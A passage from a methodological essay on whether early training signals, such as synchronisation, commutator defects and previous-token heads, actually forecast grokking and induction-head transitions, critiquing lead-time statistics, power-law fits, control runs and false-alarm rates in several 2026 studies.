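where $d$ is the difference between a run's two ranks and $n$ is the number of runs. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. An alarm that always goes off at step 200 fails immediately, because its onsets are all tied and there is nothing to rank.

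Xu reports enough detail on the Dyck and SCAN runs to calculate this. Seven settings have three seeds with a detected onset. The table lists the seeds in the order 42, 137, 2024, and its event is 98% accuracy at three consecutive evaluations.

| Task and learning rate | Onset steps | Event steps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500; 1,000; 9,000 | 29,000; 44,000; 32,000 | −1 |
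| Dyck, 0.0005 | 600; 400; 1,000 | 5,800; 6,800; 10,800 | 0.5 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 | undefined |
| Dyck, 0.01 | 900; 300; 200 | 11,900; 2,900; 3,700 | 0.5 |
| SCAN, 0.00005 | 1,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 14,500; 27,000; 14,000 | 0 |
| SCAN, 0.0001 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 | 0.5 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 | 1,800; 16,000; 4,000 | 0.87 |

The onset comes first in all 21 runs, so a sign test would give a p-value of $2^{-21}$, or about one in two million. The rank correlations vary widely. On Dyck at the lowest rate in the table, the run with the earliest onset was the last to grok.

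A shuffle test checks whether a correlation could be due to chance. It keeps the event steps fixed, randomly reassigns the onset steps among runs of the same setting, and recalculates the correlation. After many repetitions, the one-sided p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one. With three seeds there are only six possible arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, even for a perfect match. The minimum is 1/24 with four seeds and 1/120 with five.

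Several small groups can be combined if shuffling stays within each group. Xu's four arithmetic operations with three seeds each allow $6^4 = 1{,}296$ arrangements, so those 12 runs could in principle give a p-value below 0.001 for timing. For the table above, the six defined correlations average 0.23, and shuffling within each setting produces an average at least that high about 24% of the time. The 21 runs make the order look certain but offer very little evidence that the onset predicts the timing, though three seeds per setting is too few to rule out a real relationship.

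Shuffling across settings would be misleading. A low learning rate tends to delay both the onset and the event, so the two will correlate even if the signal adds no information beyond the learning rate. Correlating the lead time with the event step is also misleading, because the lead time is calculated from the event step. The alarm at step 200 would do very well on that test, since its lead is always the event step minus 200.

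Sivasankar ran shuffle tests on nine tasks, with 19 or 20 usable seeds for nearly all of them. The correlation between synchronisation and grokking was highest on $S_5$, at 0.53 with a two-sided p-value of 0.02, which is not convincing because it is the highest of nine correlations. For multiplication modulo 97 the correlation was −0.08. Ranking the runs within each task and then pooling all 178 gave a correlation of 0.18, also with a p-value of 0.02. There may be a real relationship, but it is far too weak to forecast a particular run.

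Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and recorded when each network formed a previous-token head and when it began to copy repeated text. Copying began between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.995. Howe also looked at the small improvement in copying that precedes the sudden one. Its correlation with the time of the transition was −0.03, so although it came first, it did not predict when the transition would happen.

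A high correlation isn't enough either. Howe searched for the training loss threshold that best predicted the same transitions, and the times when the loss crossed it also had a correlation of 0.977 with the transition times. The previous-token head gave a median warning of 975 steps, while the loss gave 50. In at least one run, the loss crossed its threshold 25 steps after the network had started to copy.

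## Why is coming first weak evidence of prediction?

A network that groks changes a great deal long before its test accuracy improves. In the first few hundred steps, the training loss drops, the gradients shrink, the weights move away from their random starting values, and the units begin to respond to the task. Almost any quantity that changes while the network fits its training data will therefore change first, in run after run, even if it has nothing to do with generalisation.

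Memorisation is the obvious event to compare with any proposed signal. It is easy to record as the step at which training accuracy passes 99%. If memorisation precedes grokking as reliably as the signal does, and by a wider margin, the fact that the signal appears before grokking is no evidence that it reflects anything about the coming ability.

### Nine leads and a withdrawn claim

Synchronisation, the degree to which a layer's units share a common pattern, once looked like an excellent predictor. *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* (Sivasankar, 2026), the first version of the study discussed above, measured it in nine networks that each learned addition modulo one of five primes. In all nine, the synchronisation score reached its threshold 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking (1,722 on average).

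A two-sided sign test gave a p-value of about 0.004. Because five of the nine networks shared the prime 97, Sivasankar also averaged the leads within each prime before calculating a 95% interval of 1,240 to 2,400 steps. But these calculations test only whether the typical lead is above zero, and memorisation would pass that test too.

The first version called synchronisation the earliest available predictor of the mechanism that such networks use for addition. It was compared with only one other signal, a loss computed from the seven most common wave frequencies in a later layer, which didn't come before grokking in any of the nine runs. The comparison left out training accuracy, which would have given an earlier signal in the main run. That network had memorised its training set by step 1,000, at least 3,000 steps before it grokked at step 4,000. It reached the synchronisation threshold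 at step 1,500, which was 2,500 steps before grokking.

The same nine leads also gave little reason to expect synchronisation to predict when a network would grok. The five networks that learned addition modulo 97 differed only in their seeds. Two synchronised at step 2,500 and grokked at step 3,000. Two others synchronised earlier, at steps 1,000 and 1,500, but didn't grok until step 4,000. The rank correlation across all five, calculated from the published steps, is −0.46. Five runs with a checkpoint every 500 steps can't establish a negative relationship, but they give no support for a positive one.

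In a revision, Sivasankar withdrew the "earliest predictor" claim because memorisation comes before synchronisation and synchronisation predicts the grokking step poorly. Sivasankar also withdrew a claim that synchronisation causes grokking. The evidence was an experiment that continued training from one checkpoint with different amounts of weight decay. More weight decay made grokking happen earlier, but the experiment never changed synchronisation directly.

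Two other errors made the original result look more solid than it was. One was that the first version checked its scores by shuffling the units' wave frequencies a thousand times. The score depends only on how many units share the most common frequency, which shuffling does not change. Every shuffle therefore returned the same score, apart from rounding error, so the test could not detect anything.

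The other error was in the analysis of multiplication, which grouped the inputs by their sum instead of their product. With that grouping, synchronisation appeared 10,000 steps after grokking, and Sivasankar took this as a sign that the precursor was specific to addition. When the inputs were grouped by product and the answers listed in power order, the score crossed its threshold before grokking in all 20 networks for each of two primes, and in 15 of 20 for the third.

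Sivasankar no longer relies on the original addition results, after a reader found numbers that disagreed. For example, the main run scores 0.84 at step 1,000 but is recorded as first reaching the 0.80 threshold at step 1,500. The nine leads are now useful mainly as an example of how convincing a consistent order can look.

### Memorisation as a rival signal

The revised study has 179 runs that grokked, across nine tasks, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179. In every task, its average lead was also longer than synchronisation's, whichever rule Sivasankar used to date synchronisation. For multiplication modulo 97, the networks had memorised their training data by step 200, thousands of steps before most of them generalised.

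On $S_5$, the task of combining rearrangements of five objects, 10 of the 20 networks synchronised before they had memorised the training set at step 900. So synchronisation isn't just a delayed effect of memorisation. It can begin while the network is still fitting its data, which is another reason to expect it before an event late in training.

Memorisation comes before grokking, but it isn't a useful forecast of when a network will grok. All the runs of a given task memorised at the same checkpoint, so the timing of memorisation can't separate the runs that grok early from those that grok late. More frequent checkpoints might reveal small differences between runs, but at this spacing Sivasankar couldn't adjust the analysis for memorisation time.

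Synchronisation varies from run to run, but its pooled rank correlation with the grokking step was only 0.18. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation $r$, the best straight-line forecast has a typical error of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from always guessing the average. With $r = 0.18$, the forecast reduces the error by less than 2%.

A simpler way to use a signal is to wait for its onset and add the average lead time. This beats guessing the average event step only if the lead time varies less between runs than the event step does. For multiplication modulo 113, the standard deviation was 289 steps for the grokking step and 1,124 steps for the lead time from synchronisation to grokking. Predicting from the signal in this way would therefore typically miss by almost four times as much as guessing the average grokking step. The lead time varied more than the grokking step in eight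 of the nine tasks. In the ninth, which used the rotations and reflections of a 16-sided polygon, the lead time's standard deviation was only 3% smaller than the grokking step's.

This is partly the fault of the rule, as the formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) shows:

$$\operatorname{Var}(t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{onset}}) = \operatorname{Var}(t_{\text{event}}) + \operatorname{Var}(t_{\text{onset}}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(t_{\text{event}}, t_{\text{onset}})$$

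Variation in the onset makes the gap between onset and event vary more, unless the onset closely tracks the event. With a correlation of 0.18, the gap varies less than the event only if the onset's standard deviation is less than 36% of the event's. A forecaster could reduce the added error by giving the onset less weight, but with a correlation this low, including the onset would barely improve the forecast.

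The weight-decay experiment suggests why the link is so weak. All its branches started from the same network at step 1,000, with a synchronisation score of 0.84. The network took another 3,000 steps to grok with a weight decay of 1, 1,500 steps with 2, and 1,000 steps with 3. With a weight decay of 10, training became unstable and the network never grokked. Sivasankar has not repeated this experiment with the revised methods, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. But if the delay depends on how quickly weight decay removes the memorised answers, a measure of agreement between units can't predict its length. Sivasankar suggests that a working predictor would have to track both the agreement between units and the removal of memorised answers.

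### Money and income

Economists had a similar argument about the money supply. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had collected evidence that changes in the US money supply tend to come before changes in national income. James Tobin responded with *Money and Income: Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc?* (1969), whose subtitle is the Latin name of a fallacy ("after this, therefore because of this"). He built two model economies, one in which money drives the business cycle and one in which it has no causal effect on anything.

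Money's lead over income looked more like causation in the economy where money had no effect than in the one where it did. The leads in the economy where money had no effect also matched Friedman and Schwartz's summary of the historical leads more closely. Tobin told a Federal Reserve conference in 1969 that timing is "no evidence about causation whatsoever". According to Tobin, Friedman replied that he knew better than to think otherwise. Hammond (1996), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, calls this Friedman's most famous encounter over what the lag evidence showed about causes.

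A quantity can move first without influencing what follows. For example, a central bank may supply more money when a growing economy demands it. Tobin compared this to shoe sales, which rise with national income even though making more shoes could not steer the economy. Measuring the money supply by its growth rate can then create a lead. Suppose income follows a regular wave and the money supply moves exactly in step with it. The growth rate of money still peaks a quarter of a cycle before income does, because a wave rises fastest midway between its trough and its peak. A training signal that measures a rate of change can move early for the same reason.

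Tobin was writing about causes, but a forecaster can use a series that doesn't cause the event, as long as its timing is reliably related to the event's.

### How steady is the wait after an onset?

The onset and event steps in Xu's Dyck and SCAN runs were only weakly rank-correlated. The table counts the pairs of runs at each learning rate in which the run with the earlier onset also grokked earlier. Comparing pairs adds one more learning rate, 0.003 on Dyck. The last two columns give standard deviations, because the spread of the lead times shows how consistent the wait after an onset is. The correlations and the table are calculated from Xu's published steps, and Xu does not report them.

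| Task and learning rate | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Onsets tied | Spread of event steps | Spread of lead times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7,900 | 14,200 |
| Dyck, 0.0005 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2,600 | 2,400 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Dyck, 0.003 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 640 | 990 |
| Dyck, 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 4,600 |
| SCAN, 0.00005 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7,400 | 7,100 |
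| SCAN, 0.0001 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 360 | 450 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7,600 | 7,500 |

The run with the earlier onset grokked first in nine pairs and second in eight, which is about what coin tosses would give. The other five pairs had tied onsets. SCAN looks a little better than Dyck, with five pairs in agreement and two reversed, but that is a small difference in a small sample.

Two SCAN runs at a learning rate of 0.0005 both had their onset at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. An observer could not have predicted this fourfold difference from the onset times.

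The spreads give the same impression. The spread of the lead times from onset to event is never more than about 10% smaller than the spread of the event steps. On Dyck at the lowest rate in the table, it is almost twice as large.

With so few runs, a moderate relationship could go undetected. One as strong as Howe found between previous-token heads and copying would be much harder to miss, because fewer than one pair of runs in ten would be in the wrong order.

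### The lead-time power law

Xu also reports a regularity across learning rates that seems to offer more. When a run takes longer to grok, the lead time grows as a power of the event step:

$$\Delta t = C\, t_{\text{event}}^{\,\alpha}$$

| Task | Exponent $\alpha$ | $R^2$ | Runs in the fit, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 1.27 | 0.97 | 43 |
| SCAN | 1.18 | 0.990 | 11 |
| Dyck | 1.13 | 0.908 | 14 |

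Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in lead time, on a logarithmic scale, that the fitted line accounts for. With an exponent of 1.27, a run that took twice as long to grok would have about 2.4 times the lead, compared with twice the lead if the exponent were 1. Xu concludes that generalisation is likely to follow the onset within a predictable window, and that the signal is most useful in slow runs, where the wait is longest.

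The trouble, as with the alarm at step 200, is that the lead time contains the event step. Suppose the onset comes at the same step $c$ in every run. The slope of the lead time against the event step $t$, with both on logarithmic scales, is then

$$\frac{d\log(t-c)}{d\log t} = \frac{t}{t-c}$$

which is always above 1. If $c$ is 1,000, the slope is 2 for a run that groks at step 2,000, 1.11 at step 10,000, and very close to 1 at step 100,000. A fit across a range of runs averages these slopes and gives an exponent somewhat above 1.

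In Xu's SCAN runs, an alarm that always goes off at step 1,000 closely reproduces the reported law. Fitting the same 11 runs with this alarm in place of the measured onsets gives an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985. The measured onsets give 1.18 and 0.990, so the fit can hardly distinguish the commutator defect from a fixed alarm.

More generally, let the onset grow locally as the event step to the power $\varepsilon$, and let $f$ be the onset step divided by the event step. Differentiating the logarithm of the lead time gives a slope of

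$$\alpha = \frac{1-\varepsilon f}{1-f} = 1 + \frac{f(1-\varepsilon)}{1-f}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the onset always comes at the same fraction of the way to the event, and $\alpha$ is exactly 1. A slope $\alpha$ above 1 means $\varepsilon$ is below 1, so the onset grows less than proportionally with the event step. Xu presents this as an advantage because the warning covers a larger share of a slow run. It is closer to a drawback for a forecaster, who can learn little about a delay in the event from an onset that barely moves with it.

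Fitting the onset itself is more informative. On SCAN, the onset grows roughly as the event step to the power 0.28, and $R^2$ falls from 0.99 to 0.56. So a run that takes ten times as long to grok has an onset less than twice as late. The slowest SCAN run grokked 68 times as late as the fastest, but its onset was under four times as late. The averages for modular arithmetic look similar. Xu's figures imply that the average onset rose fivefold, from near step 1,600 at a learning rate of 0.001 to near step 8,000 at 0.00003, while the average event step rose about fiftyfold.

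A forecaster has to estimate the event step from the onset. If the onset were exactly proportional to the event step to the power 0.28, the event step would be proportional to the onset to the power 3.6, and a 10% error in the onset would become an error of about 40% in the predicted event step. With 100 to 500 steps between measurements, onset errors of 10% or more must be common.

The exponents also depend on which runs enter the fit. Xu gives 14 as the number of Dyck runs, but the table lists 15 with a positive lead, and reproducing the exponent of 1.13 requires all 15. Without the run that Xu labels "late onset", the exponent drops to 0.97 and the lead no longer grows faster than the event step. For modular arithmetic, the fit covers the 43 of 72 runs (four operations, six learning rates and three seeds) that had a detectable onset. A fit on logarithmic scales can't include a lead of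 zero or less, so runs in which the signal appeared at the same time as the event or after it would drop out anyway.

Even a correct law of this form would not yet be a forecast. At the moment of onset the observer knows the onset step, while the law requires the event step, which is the unknown. One can try to solve for it. With the coefficients that Xu reports for SCAN, the equation is

$$t_{\text{event}} - 0.149\, t_{\text{event}}^{\,1.18} = t_{\text{onset}}$$

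The left side of the equation rises to about 2,400 when the event step is near 15,600, then falls to zero near 39,000. For an onset at step 2,000, the equation therefore has two solutions, at event steps of about 8,100 and 24,400. The two SCAN runs with that onset grokked at steps 14,000 and 27,000. The slowest run had its onset at step 3,000, for which the equation has no solution.

The fit can fail this badly despite an $R^2$ of 0.99 because the lead time in slow runs is nearly the whole of the event step, so a modest error in the lead is very large compared with the signal's onset. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the signal's onset about 25,000 steps before training began. Any power law with an exponent above 1 will give an impossible result like this for late enough events, because the predicted lead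 eventually exceeds the number of training steps before the event.

A usable rule predicts the event step from the signal step, as with Howe's estimate that the event comes at about 1.19 times the step of the earlier signal. In the SCAN runs, predictions from a direct fit of event steps to onset steps are typically off by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. The learning rate, which the experimenter knows before training starts, predicts the event step at least as well. Among SCAN runs that share a learning rate with others, event steps typically differ from their group's average by a factor of about 2.

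### What an early marker can still offer

On SCAN, the defect's onset tends to come later in runs with lower learning rates. So the defect responds to something about the pace of training, unlike an alarm set to go off at a fixed step. Someone who didn't know a run's settings could learn a little from the onset about when the event is likely to happen.

In modular arithmetic, the defect also detects more than memorisation. Xu treats memorisation as complete by step 500 in the runs at a learning rate of 0.001, and the defect's average onset came about 1,100 steps later. By then training accuracy had little room left to improve and test accuracy had yet to reach its threshold, so someone looking at the usual curves could think learning had stopped. A rising defect is evidence that the network is still changing in some organised way. Xu makes this more modest claim in the first paper, which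 presents the defect as a way to detect a reorganisation under way, not to predict whether grokking will follow. In the later paper, Xu describes a "predictable window", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Even the claim that the signal comes first holds only at lower learning rates. At 0.003 and above, the modular arithmetic networks grokked within about 1,000 steps, and Xu describes the signal's onset as concurrent with grokking.

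How useful an early marker is depends on what the observer does with it. A researcher who wants to study the transition might start saving checkpoints more often once the defect rises. This saves a lot of storage if the transition follows after a short and fairly consistent delay. But in the slowest SCAN run, the onset came 3,000 steps into training and grokking came 112,000 steps later. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps after the onset would have produced 1,120 checkpoints by the time the network grokked, compared with 1,150 from saving at that rate from the start.

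## Which control runs does a claim of prediction need?

Nearly all the runs used to measure lead times so far eventually gained the ability. They can show how often a signal rises before a transition, but a forecaster also needs to know how often it rises when no transition follows. Measuring this requires negative runs, in which the transition never occurs. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs in which the signal meets its threshold.

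Suppose a signal rises before grokking in 19 of 20 runs. Its rise is good reason to expect grokking if it also rises in only 1 of 20 runs that don't grok, but is no evidence either way if it rises in 19 of those 20. The lead times could be identical in both cases, so analyzing them can't distinguish the two.

### What must a control match?

The best control differs from a positive run only in its seed and its outcome. Such controls are rare, because most settings lead to grokking in every seed or in none. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a comparison of learning rules, found three settings where only some seeds grokked, two of five in one setting and four of five in each of the others. At epoch 300, an internal quantity, q, differed by only about 0.1 between seeds in the same setting, and the differences didn't consistently match the outcomes.

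In a negative run, the researcher usually has to change something to keep the ability from appearing, and the signal may then respond to the change itself. Howe found this problem with a promising signal that had led grokking by 34,200 steps. The signal raised false alarms in new negative runs and turned out to respond largely to the interventions that shifted the time of grokking.

A control run can reduce this risk by keeping the side effects of a change and removing only its useful part. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), a companion paper by the same author, studies an extra training term that pushes a network's internal representations towards the true structure of the task. With this term, one network grokked 2.75 times as fast as with ordinary training from the same seed. But the term also doubled or tripled the total size of the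 weights, which could have caused the speedup instead.

To check, the author retrained 15 networks without the term, using the same starting weights and data, and made the size of their weights change as it had in the original runs. None of them generalised, and neither did any of 20 networks trained with the term but with the structure shuffled.

Control runs also need the same measurements as the runs that transition, taken on the same schedule and for the same length of time. In Xu's modular arithmetic experiments, training stops soon after a network groks, often around step 3,000, but can continue to step 200,000 if it never does. Suppose noise pushes a useless signal over its threshold in 1% of all 1,000-step stretches. The signal will then cross in about 3% of runs that stop at step 3,000 and 87% of runs that continue to step 200,000. An analyst who ignored the difference in length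 might conclude that the signal predicts a failure to grok. Peak values have the same problem, because a longer run has more chances to reach a high one.

### Comparing runs at the same training time

A negative run has no event, so it has no natural point for comparison with a positive run. The simplest solution is to measure the signal at the same step in both, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* does at epoch 300. In one family of runs that differed in weight decay, the signal, q, was lower in every run that grokked than in every run without weight decay.

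The apparently perfect separation depended on the choice of controls. The runs with the weakest weight decay grokked with q at 31.3, which was higher than in some memorising networks in other configurations. In the family with mixed outcomes, q was as high as 24.9 in runs that grokked and as low as 18.6 in runs that didn't, so no common threshold could have predicted the outcome.

In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) planned but never ran a comparison at matched training times. They trained 64 networks on addition modulo 113, with 16 seeds in each of four configurations, and measured how similar the weights of each pair of networks were. In the 16 networks that trained on 40% of the sums, the standard deviation of the similarity scores rose by a factor of about 5.6 between the memorising stage and the generalising stage.

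Further training and weight decay might have spread the scores out without any transition. To test this, Opus and Lu trained 16 control networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise. They planned to measure these networks' similarity at the same epochs as in the grokking runs. If the control scores had spread out just as much, grokking would not have been needed to explain the change. Without that analysis, as they acknowledge, the control shows only that networks don't generalise from random labels.

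The controls would have been an imperfect match anyway, because they used the same training split as the networks that saw 30% of the sums, and only the 40% group had enough grokking runs for the similarity analysis. The networks in that group also finished at very different times, between epochs 4,372 and 26,838, so a fair comparison would have required measuring the controls at many different epochs. I wouldn't rely on the factor of 5.6, because an error in the code that aligned the networks makes the similarity scores unreliable.

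### Runs without weight decay, and runs that stop too soon

Removing weight decay is an easy way to make negative runs, but it often delays grokking instead of preventing it. Wang and colleagues report that some of their networks without weight decay generalised only after step 500,000, yet their analysis stops at step 6,000. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which tests a method for speeding up grokking, gives runs without weight decay 4,000,000 steps instead of the usual 150,000. One of Xu's twelve arithmetic controls without weight decay grokked at step 41,700. If training had stopped at step 40,000, that run would have looked like a negative, and any alarm in it would have looked false.

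The same thing can happen with weight decay. In Opus and Lu's 30% group, 11 of 16 networks passed 50% test accuracy between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. The other five were still memorising when training ended at epoch 40,000, and some might have grokked with more time. Howe calls such runs budget-censored and accepts that a good signal may well rise in them.

A forecast with a time limit avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose an alarm at step 4,000 predicts grokking within 3,000 steps. If the run still hasn't grokked at step 7,000, the alarm was false, even if the network groks at step 500,000. A run that ends at step 6,000 without grokking is too short to score.

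Weight decay can also change the signal directly. Wang and colleagues found that the total size of the weights separated grokking from non-grokking runs with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a random positive run scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the runs differed in weight decay, which shrinks the weights, so the high AUROC may mostly reflect that setting. When they used the same quantity as an alarm, it went off in none of the grokking runs.

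### Tasks that a network can't generalise

Random labels remove the rule that a network would have to discover, but some labels that look random still follow a rule. Opus and Lu had planned to replace each answer with another, so that all pairs that sum to 13, for example, would get the same new label. A network could learn this by adding the numbers and looking up the label in a table with 113 entries, so they drew a separate random label for every pair. Test accuracy averaged 0.90%, close to the 0.885% that guessing would give.

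*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compares the peak of its signal in 15 random-label runs with the peak in 12 runs on real addition. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.009$), and the two averages are 1.11 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the signal would make a poor alarm despite this difference, because a threshold halfway between the averages would give false alarms in about 29% of the random-label runs and miss about 29% of the addition runs.

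A researcher can also use a real task that the network does not learn. Xu tested two such arithmetic operations, and the commutator defect grew in those runs too. This kind of control is closer to ordinary training than random labels are, but the network may learn part of the task. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, some runs that failed the grokking criterion reached test accuracies between 46% and 89%. An alarm in a run that reaches 89% is false if the event requires 98% accuracy, but correct under Yang's rule, which counts any accuracy above 50%.

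### Blocking the ability

Induction heads allow more precise controls because researchers know what a network needs to form them. Howe trained small transformers on an artificial language in which the current token sets the probabilities for the next one, and stretches of text repeat within a passage at varying distances. In a trial run, Howe found that an earlier version of the language let networks copy by position, without an induction head.

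The main experiment has 45 networks. Thirty have two layers and differ only in their seed, and all 30 learned to copy repeated text. Ten more train on the same language with every repetition removed, so they have no examples of copying to learn from. Removing repetition is a natural choice because Aoyama and colleagues found that how often and how reliably word pairs repeat strongly affects whether induction heads form. The last five networks have only one layer, which is too few for an ordinary induction head.

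The alarm goes off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reaches a score of 0.10. In all 30 positive runs, it went off before copying began. It didn't go off in any of the 15 negative runs. In the ten networks without repetition, the highest scores were between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold.

Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form in these ten networks anyway and set off false alarms. It didn't, because the text has no repetition. In this language, the current token then contains everything needed to predict the next one, so a network gains nothing by looking one token further back.

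In ordinary text, by contrast, knowing whether "because" or "king" came before "of" helps predict the next word, even if nothing in the text repeats. A network trained on such text could form previous-token heads without being close to forming an induction head, so the ten silent runs were an easy test.

### When the precursor is useful for another reason

Howe then built a second language to make the rule fail. Its next-token probabilities also depend on one bit of information about the previous token, so a previous-token head improves predictions by itself. Two earlier attempts hadn't worked. One language was impossible to learn, so forming the head didn't improve predictions, and the other had so much else to learn that copying didn't appear before training ended.

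In ten runs that blocked copying in the final version, the previous-token score crossed 0.10 every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. The same rule had made no mistakes on 15 negative runs in the first language, but it was wrong on all ten of these because the previous-token head now had another use.

Before these runs, Howe had also specified a stricter rule that requires a behavioural sign at the same evaluation. The sign is a small improvement on repeated text, too small to count as the event. Adding this requirement makes sense because a blocked network can form the previous-token head for its other use but should not get better at copying. The behavioural sign was also unreliable alone, with brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. Requiring both signs removed the false alarms in both languages, and the combined alarm still came before copying in the runs where the network learned to copy.

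Such a combined rule may not always be available. In Howe's experiments on grokking in arithmetic, some blocked networks had formed the relevant structure but could not generalise. These networks showed more apparent progress than the positive runs did before their events. No forecasting rule kept the false-alarm rate to 5%.

For the induction experiments, Howe reports no false alarms from the correctly combined rule in 33 blocked runs and calls the rate "certified". That is a little strong. If none of $n$ independent negative runs raises an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the true false-alarm rate is

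$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If no negative run gives a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 26% for ten runs and about 9% for 33. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 negative runs without a false alarm. The limit applies only to negative runs like those tested. The simple rule gave no false alarms in the first language but gave one in all ten runs in the second, and running more seeds in the first language would not have revealed this difference.

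### What counts as a false alarm?

A false positive is a control run in which the signal meets its threshold. Xu's study of Dyck and SCAN lists among its results "Controls grok: 0/6 (0%)—no false positives", which correctly reports that none of the six controls, all trained without weight decay, grokked. But if the defect, the signal in this study, had met its threshold in all six, there would have been six false positives, and the share of controls that grokked would still have been 0/6.

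The accompanying table gives the defect's onset in each of the six runs that grokked. Xu reports no onsets for the controls, either because the defect never met the threshold or because nobody recorded it. The false-alarm rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%. It may be high, because Xu's first paper describes comparable growth of the defect in arithmetic networks that trained without weight decay and never generalised.

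That first paper does count how often another signal appears in its controls. The signal is a gap between two measures of how the latest weight updates are spread across different directions. It fell sharply before grokking in all 12 positive runs but in only 1 of 12 matched controls, and the exception was the run that grokked at step 41,700. This is much closer to the count a forecaster needs. However, Xu defines the fall relative to the gap's value at the grokking step, and a run that never groks has no such step. Applying one fixed threshold to every run would be a fairer test. It might work well, since Xu reports that the gap in the controls otherwise stayed above 13, whereas it averaged less than 1 at grokking.

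The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the researcher counts runs or checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues, who monitored language models for harmful behaviour, report a false-positive rate of 2.0% per checkpoint, but none of the 12 runs that stayed safe had a false positive. If errors at that rate were independent, 23% of safe runs would have at least one, given 13 checkpoints per run. All five false positives came in runs that later turned dangerous, so someone watching those runs would have called them early warnings.

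The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 safe runs, which is encouraging, but those runs included every run on one of the training datasets. A monitor can avoid false alarms on such runs by distinguishing that dataset from the others, even if it detects nothing about the coming change. The monitor also gave little warning. Of its 20 alarms that weren't late, 16 came at the first dangerous checkpoint and only 4 came before it.

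### The price of an earlier warning

Wang and colleagues report false alarms much more fully. They tested their signal, the error of a simple linear model, on 17 runs with new seeds, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. They left out the runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalised early.

The chosen rule raises an alarm when the error exceeds ten times its baseline in two consecutive measurement windows. The alarm went off before grokking in 4 of the 5 positive runs, a detection rate of 0.80, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also went off in 6 of the 12 negative runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.50. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are very wide, 0.28 to 0.995 for detection and 0.21 to 0.79 for false alarms. Including late alarms in grokking runs lowers the median lead to 574 steps.

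A rule that picked 10 of the 17 runs at random would include at least four of the five positives about 28% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that this rule's alarms are better than chance.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published rates, show the share of alarms that would be correct, first in this test and then in a population where only 5% of runs grok.

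| Threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead | Correct alarms in the test | Correct if 5% grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps | 5 of 16 (31%) | 5.4% |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps | 4 of 10 (40%) | 7.8% |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported | 2 of 5 (40%) | 7.8% |

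The loosest rule gives the longest warning, but it raises an alarm in almost every run. The strictest rule produces half as many false alarms as the middle one, but also half as many detections, so its alarms are no more likely to be correct. Training stopped at step 6,000, so some of the runs counted as false alarms might have grokked later, but those alarms would still be of little use to someone who expected grokking within about a thousand steps.

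Wang and colleagues also report a much better-sounding AUROC of 0.93 on these 17 runs, meaning that the positive run had the higher score in 56 of the 60 possible pairs of one positive and one negative run. The strictest alarm rule can't be a simple threshold on the same scores, because it missed three positive runs and went off in three negative ones. With a threshold, those errors would put nine pairs in the wrong order and limit the AUROC to 0.85. The two results probably differ because the ranking can use a high score from any part of a run, while an alarm counts as a detection only if it comes before grokking. When the researchers ranked a slightly different set of runs by each run's highest error, the AUROC was 0.41, a little worse than guessing.

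In another group of 16 runs with different seeds, 5 grokked and 11 did not, and the rule gave no alarm in any of them. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with the lowest rates inside the two 95% intervals, the probability of no alarms in 16 runs would be only about 1.4%. Wang and colleagues describe the difference between the two groups as sensitivity to the choice of seeds. With both groups combined, the rule detected 4 of 10 grokking runs and gave false alarms in 6 of 23 others.

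### How many alarms would be right in practice?

An observer who sees an alarm wants to know the chance that the ability is really coming. This depends on how common the transition is, as well as on the signal. If a share $b$ of all runs have the transition, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In the test by Wang and colleagues, 5 of 17 runs grokked, so $b$ was 29%. With $d = 0.80$ and $f = 0.50$, the formula gives 4 correct alarms out of 10, which matches the table. Researchers choose settings in which many runs grok, but a rare ability may appear in a much smaller share of runs.

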